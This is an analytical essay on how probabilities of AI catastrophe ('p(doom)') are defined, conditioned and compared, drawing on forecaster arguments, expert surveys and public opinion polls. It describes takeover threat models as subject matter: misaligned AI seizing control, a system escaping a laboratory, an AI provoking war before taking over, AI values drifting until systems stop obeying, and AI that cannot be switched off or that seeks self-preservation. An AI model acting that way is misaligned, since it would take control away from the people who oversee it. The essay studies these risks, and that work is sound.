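The philosophers apply this to several imaginary forecasters. The last column, which removes any chance of a ban, is an addition.

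| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom | Doom without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

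The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, because each premise holds only if a route to safety fails. Someone who doubts Carlsmith's conclusion can call each of his steps speculative, but to doubt doom in this argument they have to say what will save humanity and how likely it is to work. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus happens. To keep the probability of doom below 5%, they then need more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if neither does. Cappelen and colleagues think the challenges facing each route to safety make the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable.

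This argument still depends on any one of the four being enough for survival. Carlsmith's critic supposed instead that survival needs several things to go right. If it needs four, each 50% likely given the ones before, humanity has a 6.25% chance of surviving. The moderate optimist also uses 50% at each of four steps, but gets 6.25% as the probability of doom.

The routes depend on people to very different degrees. A technical plateau requires no human response, a ban is entirely a human response, and oversight requires constant work. Alignment may come easily or take enormous effort. The time frame also makes the response much more demanding than in Carlsmith's argument, where it has to hold until 2070. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead, so a ban has to last that long, and small yearly failures of oversight have time to add up. None of their examples of societies learning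 from accidents has lasted a thousand years.

Their outcome also differs from Carlsmith's. Doom covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people considerable freedom in their private lives. Carlsmith would probably count that world as disempowerment, so his 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are close only by coincidence.

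### With effort and without it

Christiano's figures come closest to a direct comparison. He put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15% with the efforts he expects and about 50% with none. He had first compared the 50% with his 22% for any AI takeover, and correcting this raised the apparent benefit of those efforts from 28 percentage points to 35. He thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely if nobody ever made any effort and nothing else went wrong first.

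A commenter gave 95% or more for things going badly if governance of AI is "non-existent or mostly ineffective". Christiano, whose own figure was 50%, saw a real disagreement, since he had very little idea how serious the problem of takeover would turn out to be. But the two figures also assume different things. The commenter later explained that the condition was that whatever people tried proved insufficient for the actual level of danger. If the danger turns out to be mild, companies might prevent a takeover with ordinary precautions, and that condition wouldn't be met. Christiano's 50% includes such cases, most of which the 95% leaves out.

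Christiano warned that "no effort" doesn't seem to be a fully coherent counterfactual. Companies have reasons of their own to fix AI systems that disobey, since customers want a good product and employees may be worried. It is hard to say which of these fixes would still happen without effort, or where voluntary measures end and regulation begins. In his own version of the counterfactual, governments pass no new laws against AI, but developers still sell AI systems to police forces and armies, which use them to enforce existing laws and win wars.

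Another AI researcher, comparing views with Ord's, also put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, but assumed that longtermists (people who give priority to the long-term future) do nothing while everyone else carries on working. If longtermists could halve the risk, the researcher's unconditional estimate would be 1 in 20, half of Ord's.

| Estimate | With the expected response | Without it | What "without" means |
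|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all existential risks, 100 years | 1 in 6 | About 1 in 3 | Concern and resources stay at their current level |
| Christiano, takeover by human-built AI | 15% | About 50% | No effort to avoid takeover |
| AI researcher, existential risk from AI | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | Longtermists do nothing |

The ratios of two or three in this table therefore do not all measure the same thing. Ord's baseline includes all the safety work people were already doing in 2020, while Christiano's excludes it.

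### When a warning lowers the forecast

An alarming event can make one kind of estimate rise and the other fall. Let $b$ be the probability of catastrophe under business as usual, and $r$ the share of that risk that the forecaster expects people to remove. The all-things-considered estimate is

$$a = b(1 - r).$$

Suppose a forecaster starts with $b$ = 30% and expects people to remove a third of the risk, so $a$ is 20%. Then an AI system escapes from a laboratory and does some damage before anyone stops it. The forecaster raises $b$ to 40%, but also sees governments take the danger seriously and now expects them to remove two thirds of the risk. The new $a$ is about 13%, lower than before even though the forecaster now thinks AI is more dangerous.

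Whether warnings work like this depends on their size. Cappelen and colleagues point out that small accidents are likely but probably won't persuade anyone to ban anything, while one large enough to persuade everyone is less likely and could itself destroy humanity. For a warning to work, people must also blame the AI and not believe that a small adjustment would have prevented the accident. In Carlsmith's argument, a very large warning is bad news. Once the first four premises have come true, including trillion-dollar damage, his figures give a 38% chance of existential catastrophe (0.4 × 95%), over seven times his original total.

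Cappelen and colleagues conclude that preventing a smaller AI disaster could allow a larger one. In one scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restrains AI research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing an accident also prevents the harm it would do. They suggest more work on turning accidents and near misses into support for a ban.

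A 2026 forum post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, gives a real example of mixed effects. After a year in which AI incidents drew attention from companies and officials, its author became more hopeful that people could identify and stop a misaligned AI, but still put the probability at only 30%. Other evidence from that year was discouraging, and the author's estimate of doom rose from 37.5% to 42.2%. The estimated probability of coming close to doom but pulling back in time roughly doubled, from about 7% to about 15%.

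The post also calls its headline figure of 17.42% "all-things-considered", but there the phrase means adjusted for what other forecasters believe, not for what governments will do. The author gave 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' much lower forecast. Readers have to check which adjustment the phrase refers to.

### Different decisions

All-things-considered estimates suit people who can't do much about the outcome. Someone deciding how much to save for old age wants to know the probability of a catastrophe given whatever others will do to stop it. Ord's 1 in 10 is an estimate of that probability, and the business-as-usual figure would overstate it.

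A government deciding whether to act needs an estimate that doesn't already assume its response. If ministers read that the risk is 1 in 10, find this tolerable and cancel their plans for regulation, the risk may rise, because the estimate may have assumed that regulation. The opposite mistake is to assume that nothing people do will change the risk. One commenter on Isaac King's essay about p(doom) complained that people treat it like a physical constant, when it could go up or down dramatically depending on what humanity does.

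The useful quantity is the difference that a particular measure makes, which the business-as-usual figure alone doesn't give. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant to decisions than the unconditional probability. The difference between Christiano's 15% and 50% puts the value of all efforts together at 35 percentage points, but it doesn't show how much one more research team or law would add, which could be almost nothing or several points.

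The imaginary forecasters show that a p(doom) reveals little about how much it depends on the assumed human response. If a ban became impossible, the cultural plateau fan's estimate would rise by about 20 points and the alignment fan's by about 5. The pessimist's p(doom) is higher than either of theirs, but would rise by only 7 points.

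## Which causes are counted

Two forecasters who expect the same human response can still blame AI for different disasters. Axios explained p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, without specifying how. An estimate may include or leave out at least five routes:

- Takeover by misaligned AI: AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones gain control of the world.
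- Deliberate misuse: people use AI to do enormous harm, for example in a terrorist attack.
- War made likelier by AI: humans fight the war, but without AI they would have kept the peace or done less damage.
- A human group seizing power: a government, a company or a few individuals use obedient AI systems to gain permanent control over everyone else.
- Gradual loss of human influence: people hand over work and decisions to AI until they can no longer change course.

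A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum described how the gradual route might go. AI takes over nearly all work within about a decade, and people retire, keeping only nominal power. The AI systems serve people willingly at first, but the systems' values drift until they decide to stop obeying. The writer thought this could happen despite near-perfect alignment and without any deception. The writer gave a single-digit percent chance to a sudden takeover that quickly kills everyone, but a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment from any cause.

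*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, which are abrupt disasters such as an overt takeover, from "accumulative" risks, in which smaller, connected disruptions build up until society passes a critical threshold. Some estimates combine the two. In a 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a researcher who works on gradual disempowerment wrote that humanity could lose all power and go extinct, either quickly through a rogue AI or more slowly, and that this "could be more likely than not". This estimate doesn't give a separate likelihood for each route.

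### An AI-designed pathogen

Suppose someone has an AI system design a pathogen and then releases it, causing a pandemic that kills more than 10% of humanity. Some forecasters would count this as AI risk because the attacker couldn't have designed the pathogen without AI. Others would count it as biological risk because a person released the pathogen and the AI only followed instructions.

Which causes are counted can change an estimate a lot. For example, several forecasters might all give a 2% chance that misaligned AI causes a mass-death catastrophe this century, a 3% chance that an AI-designed pathogen does, and a 1% chance that a pathogen not designed by AI does. For simplicity, they assume that at most one of these will happen.

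| Where they count the AI-designed pathogen | AI risk | Biological risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Under biology | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Under both | 5% | 4% | 9% |

The forecasters in the first row appear to be two and a half times as worried about AI as those in the second, although both groups agree on how likely each event is. Either way of counting is defensible. Someone who wants to know how much of the danger involves AI and how much involves disease can also count the pathogen under both headings, but the two figures then add up to more than the true total of 6%.

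The 2022 tournament that Hadshar wrote up had separate questions about AI and engineered pathogens, so its participants faced this choice. The expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 faced it too. Panel members who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who attributed a smaller share treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Some of the disagreement about AI's share is therefore about how to classify disasters.

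### The 2021 survey of scenarios

A broad definition of AI risk covers every catastrophe that different decisions about AI would have prevented. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) used a definition of this kind and then asked researchers which scenarios they had in mind. In August 2020 they sent their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 researchers, mostly at AI safety and governance organisations. The 75 who answered (56%) gave a median probability of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI.

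For the questions about scenarios, respondents had to assume that such a catastrophe had occurred. They then estimated the probability of each of these explanations:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
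| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future |
| War | Humans fight a war that would not have led to catastrophe without developments in AI |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI, outside a war of that kind |
| Other | Anything else |

The first scenario is named after a book by Nick Bostrom, and the next two come from a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano. In this survey, the AI-designed pathogen would count as misuse, or as war if an army released it in a war that AI had caused.

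The medians for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. Respondents disagreed much more than these similar medians suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The average difference between respondents' answers and the mean ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points across scenarios. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different scenario. Most respondents were also unsure of their answers, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answering at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be of the odds on a fair die).

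These figures are shares of a risk, so they don't measure its size. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 50% could divide it up identically. A share can also fall without the scenario becoming any less likely. If a researcher's total goes from 10% to 20% and the share for "Superintelligence" goes from 40% to 20%, the probability of that scenario stays at 4%. Clarke and colleagues reported that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field, and similarly suggested that these people might have come to expect some other disaster first.

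The survey counted a catastrophe as "due to AI" if it was existential and humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. In the LessWrong discussion of the survey, a commenter noticed that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without human-level AI, if a well-aligned AI would have prevented the war. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have told respondents so. Another commenter objected to combining the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little. The researchers saw both as cases in which better decisions about AI would have saved humanity. That is consistent, but few people who read that experts see a 10% risk from AI would think it included a nuclear war that AI could have prevented.

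### A figure for takeover alone

The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems gain control. A few of the scenarios that people described under "other" were variations on these three, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. (The three separate medians add up to only 30% to 37.5%, since medians of parts need not add up to the median total.)

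A researcher whose answers matched these medians could report several different numbers as a p(doom). Counting every route gives 10%. Counting only takeover by misaligned AI gives 0.5 × 10%, or 5%, and counting only the sudden victory of a single hostile system gives a little over 1%. Multiplying medians is imprecise, but these differences are too large to be explained by that imprecision. It is debatable whether all of the 5% counts as takeover, since humans lose only "some influence" in part 1 of "What failure looks like".

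To turn a takeover figure into a total, we need to know how likely the forecaster thinks other routes are, and few people publish that. One exception is a critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everybody. The critic gave a p(doom) of 2.6%, defined as the odds of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone", and put the chance that AI will be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment "in other ways in the near future" at about 8%.

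The words "in other ways" separate the two categories, so it is reasonable to add them, which gives about 10.6%. The p(doom) of 2.6% is about a quarter of that total. But only the 8% is limited to the near future. The phrase "will be used" also suggests deliberate action by people, so it is unclear whether the 8% includes accidents or a gradual loss of influence. If it excludes them, the critic's total for AI should be higher than 10.6%.

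The 2.6% has a wording problem too. It comes from multiplying the chances that several things go wrong:

- Someone builds superintelligence: 90%.
- Today's training methods don't make it safe by default: 30%.
- Researchers then fail to solve alignment: 30%.
- No smaller disaster leads people to shut AI down in time: roughly even odds.
- The AI is able to kill everyone: 80%.

The product is about 3%, close enough to 2.6% given the rough figure for smaller disasters. However, the last step is about killing everyone, so an AI that could rule humanity but not exterminate it would fail that step despite meeting the critic's definition of doom. Elsewhere, the essay gives the same 2.6% as the chance of "extinction from misalignment", which fits the calculation better.

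In Christiano's 2023 figures, which include mass deaths without a takeover, takeover accounts for nearly half of the chance of a ruined future. A 5% chance of takeover implies a total of 10% if takeover makes up half of the total, and 20% if it makes up a quarter, the critic's figure.

### The same route or different routes?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of those contacted. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and the other saw it as an agent that humans may not be able to control. Overall, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly, and 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

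These statements are all about AI systems escaping human control, so the experts clearly disagree about that route to catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strong agreement, AI safety researchers averaged 1.3 for the statement about turning AI off, and academics averaged 2.9. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

Field didn't ask for a probability of doom or offer statements about misuse, war or dictatorship, so the agreement scores can't show whether people who dismiss takeover fear something else. Some written answers suggest they do. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one person said the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically, not evil AI destroying humanity. Another thought people wrongly expected the risk to come from rogue AI and overlooked slow harms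 to society, such as fake news and growing inequality. Such worries might help explain why 77% of respondents said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks while 43% called those risks overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both.

Field's explanation is that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Respondents who were less familiar with its concepts did tend to be less concerned, but the correlations were weak (0.3 at most). The written answers suggest that some sceptics may know the argument for takeover but have a different danger in mind. Field published only a selection of these answers, so it's unclear how common this is.

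*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI. Over three rounds in late 2025, participants answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could revise their own. They estimated the chance that each risk would have catastrophic results by 2030 if nobody took further measures against AI risks. The mean estimate was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the concentration of power and about 17% for AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals.

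The experts disagreed about how likely each route was to lead to catastrophe and about which routes were most concerning. Their estimates differed sharply for misaligned AI and the concentration of power, where no historical record exists to guide them. When each expert chose three top concerns from the whole list, only 27% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. The mean estimates are hard to compare across routes because a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an outcome such as permanent authoritarian rule. For the concentration of power, some experts may have pictured a dictatorship in which few people die.

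Opinion about which routes deserve attention also changes. The 2021 survey had no separate scenario for a human group seizing power with AI, so respondents who feared this had to put it under misuse or "other". In the February 2026 survey of people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, 43 of 59 respondents wanted the field to spend more on preventing such a seizure, while on average respondents slightly favoured spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. These answers concern where extra money would help, so someone could give them and still think misaligned AI more dangerous.

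### When probabilities can be added

For any two routes A and B,

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B).$$

Two estimates can simply be added if no future counts under both headings and if they share an outcome, a deadline and a set of assumptions. Clarke and colleagues defined some of their scenarios to exclude others. For example, part 1 of "What failure looks like" leaves out cases where part 2 or "Superintelligence" also occurs. But they acknowledged that overlaps remained. If an AI system provokes a nuclear war to weaken humanity and then takes control, the catastrophe fits both "Superintelligence" and war.

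The 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues studied overlap. One category covers people who use AI to make weapons, and another covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities, including weapons design. In a footnote, the researchers say that AI help with a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both". Without further measures, 18 of the risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 5% chance. These chances add up to at least 210%, which is impossible for a probability.

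The chance that at least one catastrophe happens must be no lower than the largest single figure, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. If the 24 risks were independent, it would be at least

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \times 0.95^{6} \approx 89\%.$$

The risks are probably far from independent, because one attack can fall into several categories and a failure of regulation would make many risks worse at once. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers against inferring from the separate figures that it is high.

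People don't seem to arrive at their totals by adding up routes either. In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents gave higher answers to the question that named loss of control as the cause than to the one that covered every cause. A forecaster can avoid both problems by estimating the total first, then dividing it among routes, with a rule for events that fit more than one. One such rule assigns each event to whoever made the last decision that led to it. Under this rule, the AI-designed pathogen counts as misuse by a person, and the nuclear war that an AI provokes before taking control counts as a takeover.

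## Public opinion polls on AI and human extinction

Pollsters rarely ask the general public for a probability of doom. They measure five different things, and the results look very inconsistent unless readers distinguish between them.

- How worried people are. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which adds up to 73%.
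- How likely they think extinction is. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.
- Whether they agree with a warning. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70% of voters agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
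- How AI ranks among other threats. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov (2025) had 1,128 American adults choose up to three things "most likely to cause human extinction". Robots or AI got 16%.
- What probability they give. Asked for a percentage, the college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 survey gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100.

One person could give all the majority answers without contradicting herself. If she put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, she might be very concerned and might well want governments to treat it as a priority. She would still say that extinction was unlikely, and she could leave AI out of her top three threats because she fears nuclear war, climate change and pandemics more.

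### Concern is not expectation

The Quinnipiac question is about whether AI systems "could potentially threaten" survival. Something can threaten a person's life without ending it, and "could" and "potentially" weaken the claim further. Concern also depends on both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. Some respondents may take into account how remote they think the danger is, while others may report only how terrible it would be if it happened.

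In a hypothetical poll of 100 people, 73 put the chance of extinction at 1% and the other 27 put it at zero. If everyone who sees any chance is concerned, the poll will show 73% concerned, although nobody expects extinction and the average probability is 0.73%. The result would be the same if the 73 had put the chance at 90%, but the average would be about 66%. Some people who think disaster is likely might also not be counted as concerned, because they think it is unavoidable and have stopped worrying about it.

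In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for Our World in Data, Roser (2026) restated the result as most Americans believing "there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair paraphrase, because it's hard to be concerned about something you think impossible. But this is a very modest belief, which most of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would share, even though their median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%.

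Headlines can be less careful. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, covered a Politico poll in which most people accepted that AI could destroy humanity. People can accept that something is possible without being terrified of it. In a British poll the same month, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This wording is also ambiguous, because a person who thought the chance was 2% could reasonably choose either answer.

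Some of the 73% concerned about human survival were probably thinking of people misusing AI, so the figure doesn't measure fear of an AI takeover. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but harm to people is much broader than extinction.

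The Argument's 27% is closer to a measure of what voters expect, though "likely" has no fixed meaning and some people may use it for a chance well below half. Jain's title adds that these voters "don't care". The evidence is that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and that 25% thought extinction likely without naming it. That is a demanding test of caring, because a voter can worry a good deal about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. The figures also imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, so most of the 6% must have had other reasons, perhaps jobs.

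### The same question since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". Respondents can choose answers from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned", or say they aren't sure.

| When | Adults surveyed | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
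| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | | | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The two 2023 rows come from YouGov (2023) and a second YouGov poll that year, the next from MarketingProfs, and the last two from YouGov (2025), which described the six-point change between March and June 2025 as an increase. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll had the same, the margin for the difference is $\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2}$, or nearly six points, so the rise is close to the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. Over the whole period, concern fell by about ten points and then recovered most of the loss, so a writer could report either growing or shrinking fear by choosing the starting date.

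In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adults a broader question, about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. That is two points lower than the June 2025 figure for AI alone, though it should be at least as high because AI is a technology. The polls had different respondents and were eight months apart, so a gap that small isn't meaningful.

By September 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

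Research on political messages offers one possible reason. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests such messages, tried to persuade respondents to worry about catastrophic risks by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. But this test may not explain why liberals changed their minds over three years, since they may have had other reasons, such as distrust of the companies. Engagious also found that respondents supported six proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll who wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards may not have been thinking about extinction.

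### Why 73% and 43% are hard to compare

Quinnipiac's figure is 30 points higher than YouGov's from June 2025. The wording may explain some of the gap, since threatening survival is a lower bar than ending the human race, but the polls also differ in at least three other ways.

Timing may explain part of the gap between the polls. Quinnipiac released its poll on 30 September 2026, after weeks of news about rogue AI agents and warnings from inside the AI companies. But timing can't easily explain the whole gap, because YouGov's figures from the same month were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Moderates would have to be far more worried than both groups to bring the total to 73%.

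The polls also recruit people differently. Quinnipiac phones randomly generated numbers, while YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. The Pew Research Center found 3% on a panel it had recruited at random.

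YouGov deals with this by weighting its samples to match the population on gender, age, race, education, past votes and several other traits. Weighting can't correct for a trait that the pollster leaves out, and familiarity with AI might be such a trait. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. If volunteers for online surveys know more about AI than other people do, the panel should overstate concern. The true gap between the two polls would then be larger than the reported one.

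Finally, the polls differ in the answers they offer. YouGov includes "if at all" in its question, which signals that having no concern is acceptable, and lets people say they aren't sure. Quinnipiac's question, as Roser quotes it, omits "if at all", and only about 2% of its respondents fell outside the four levels of concern.

### Agreeing with whatever is put to you

People without a firm opinion tend to agree with a statement read to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. It matters most for questions about warnings, because agreeing is easy and few people have a prepared argument against making extinction risk a priority. The statement that 70% of voters agreed with also lists AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so disagreeing can feel like making light of all three.

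Majority support for preparing for a threat is, by itself, weak evidence of widespread alarm. YouGov found that 64% of Britons thought the government should have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, but 62% wanted plans for meteorites. The figures for climate change, pandemics and nuclear threats were between 82% and 88%, so people do distinguish between dangers.

Another way to spot acquiescence is to look for people who accept statements that fit poorly together. Android Central (2025) reported in a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, citing a poll of 1,770 adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo in October 2025. In the same poll, 61% called it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". If more than half also called it likely that AI will destroy humanity, more than one person in ten must have called both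 likely. Both statements could be true, because people could destroy themselves with AI weapons that are no smarter than they are. But the overlap suggests that some respondents called each scenario likely as it came up, without considering how the scenarios fitted together.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) provides some evidence on acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In the survey, 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. If everybody answered, at least 21% must have agreed with both, but that is weak evidence of acquiescence because both can easily be true. Two statements that pull in opposite directions are a better test. On life for the average person, 45.4% agreed that AI would make it better,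 and 34.9% agreed that AI would make it worse. At most about a third of respondents can have agreed with both, so acquiescence doesn't dominate the answers. None of these statements is about extinction, where people have had less occasion to form a view and the tendency could be stronger.

Pollsters can avoid the problem by asking people to choose between two opposing answers. Quinnipiac, for example, asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 53% chose harm. The question about human survival doesn't offer an opposing answer.

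### Middle answers and "don't know"

Many people choose a middle option when a poll offers one. Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in June 2026 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 37% said they were equally concerned and excited, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. Quinnipiac's question about harm and good had no middle option, and 53% chose harm, 34% chose good and 13% gave no opinion.

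| | Negative | Middle or no opinion | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 53% | 13% | 34% |

The negative share is almost identical, while the positive share is nearly four times as high without the middle option. The people who choose the middle option when it is offered seem to be those who lean towards optimism. But Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about consequences, and a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel nervous about it. Roser concludes from five surveys, including ones by Pew and Quinnipiac, that wording changes the size of the gap but not its direction. In all five, more Americans were negative than positive. This conclusion is about general attitudes to AI and doesn't extend to extinction, which none of the five main questions mentions.

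YouGov's August 2025 survey allows a cleaner comparison because the same people answered two similar questions. When asked how they felt about AI, 24% were positive, 38% were negative, 33% chose "neither positive nor negative" and 3% said they didn't know. When asked whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, 25% were positive, 36% were negative, 20% called them about equal and 19% didn't know. The share who took neither side was about the same for both questions, but many more people said they didn't know when the question called for a judgement about society.

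Excluding unsure respondents can change whether a poll shows that most people are concerned about AI causing human extinction. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of respondents were concerned, 40% were not, and 13% weren't sure. Without the unsure respondents, the concerned share rises to 53%.

Eileen Yam, who works on Pew's AI surveys, told 80,000 Hours that Pew often lets respondents answer "Not sure" because AI isn't at the front of most people's minds. On some questions about AI, around a fifth of respondents choose that answer. A pollster who leaves it out gets opinions from some of these people but can't tell those opinions from considered ones.

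Checklists can also produce different results from scales. In a YouGov survey of 1,099 adults at the end of March 2026, people ticked every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 47% ticked "concerned". That is well below Quinnipiac's 73%, although anyone concerned that AI might threaten human survival is presumably concerned about AI. People may tick a word only when they feel it strongly, whereas a scale lets them report slight unease as "somewhat concerned". The 38% who told Quinnipiac they were "very concerned" may be more comparable to the people who would tick "concerned" on a checklist.

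### When extinction is the only danger named

A poll question about extinction raises the idea with people who might not have thought about it for months. Around the time of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, YouGov asked Britons what they thought of first when AI came up. *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% thought first of risks to humanity's survival and 50% of everyday matters such as jobs and society. Many of the other 82% might still have said they were concerned about extinction if asked.

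Polls that ask about several harms show that extinction is near the bottom of the list of public concerns, which a poll about extinction alone could not show. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 16% were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 63% about deepfakes (fake video and audio) and 50% about people becoming more dependent on technology. In the early 2026 survey, 84% were at least somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, compared with 41% about the end of the human race.

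It is less clear whether the other items lower the figure for extinction. In April 2023 YouGov followed its large poll with another that covered several possible causes of extinction. At least four of them worried more people than AI did, but nearly half of respondents were still concerned about AI, much as in the earlier poll. Listing other dangers alongside AI seems not to have changed how many people were concerned about it, at least when respondents could express concern about every item.

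Limiting the number of choices changes the result much more. In the August 2025 list, where people could pick only three causes of extinction, nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, pandemics 26% and asteroids 22%, ahead of AI's 16%. Some of those who left AI out may have been quite worried about it but had three greater fears. Only 12% of Democrats picked AI, compared with 18% of Republicans, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Democrats were less afraid of it. They had fewer choices left for AI because 56% of them picked climate change and 35% picked a pandemic, compared with 12% and 19% of Republicans.

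On the same list, 3% picked a zombie apocalypse and 2% an alien invasion, which gives a rough idea of how many answers were careless or joking. If careless answers are spread fairly evenly across the options, they account for only a small part of the 16%.

### The experiments that are missing

These comparisons all use separate polls or separate questions, so they can suggest how wording affects answers about extinction but can't prove it. A split-sample experiment could prove it, because random assignment makes the groups alike in everything except the question. Few published experiments have tested questions about extinction from AI this way on the general public. AI Impacts randomised its wordings only among AI researchers, and the survey of college graduates didn't randomise.

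A pollster could test the effect of wording by giving half of a sample Quinnipiac's phrase about threatening survival and the other half YouGov's phrase about ending the human race, in the same week and with the same answer options. Other groups could get the question with or without a "not sure" option, or before or after questions about jobs and deepfakes. To separate worry from expectation, the pollster could also ask everyone for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by a stated date.

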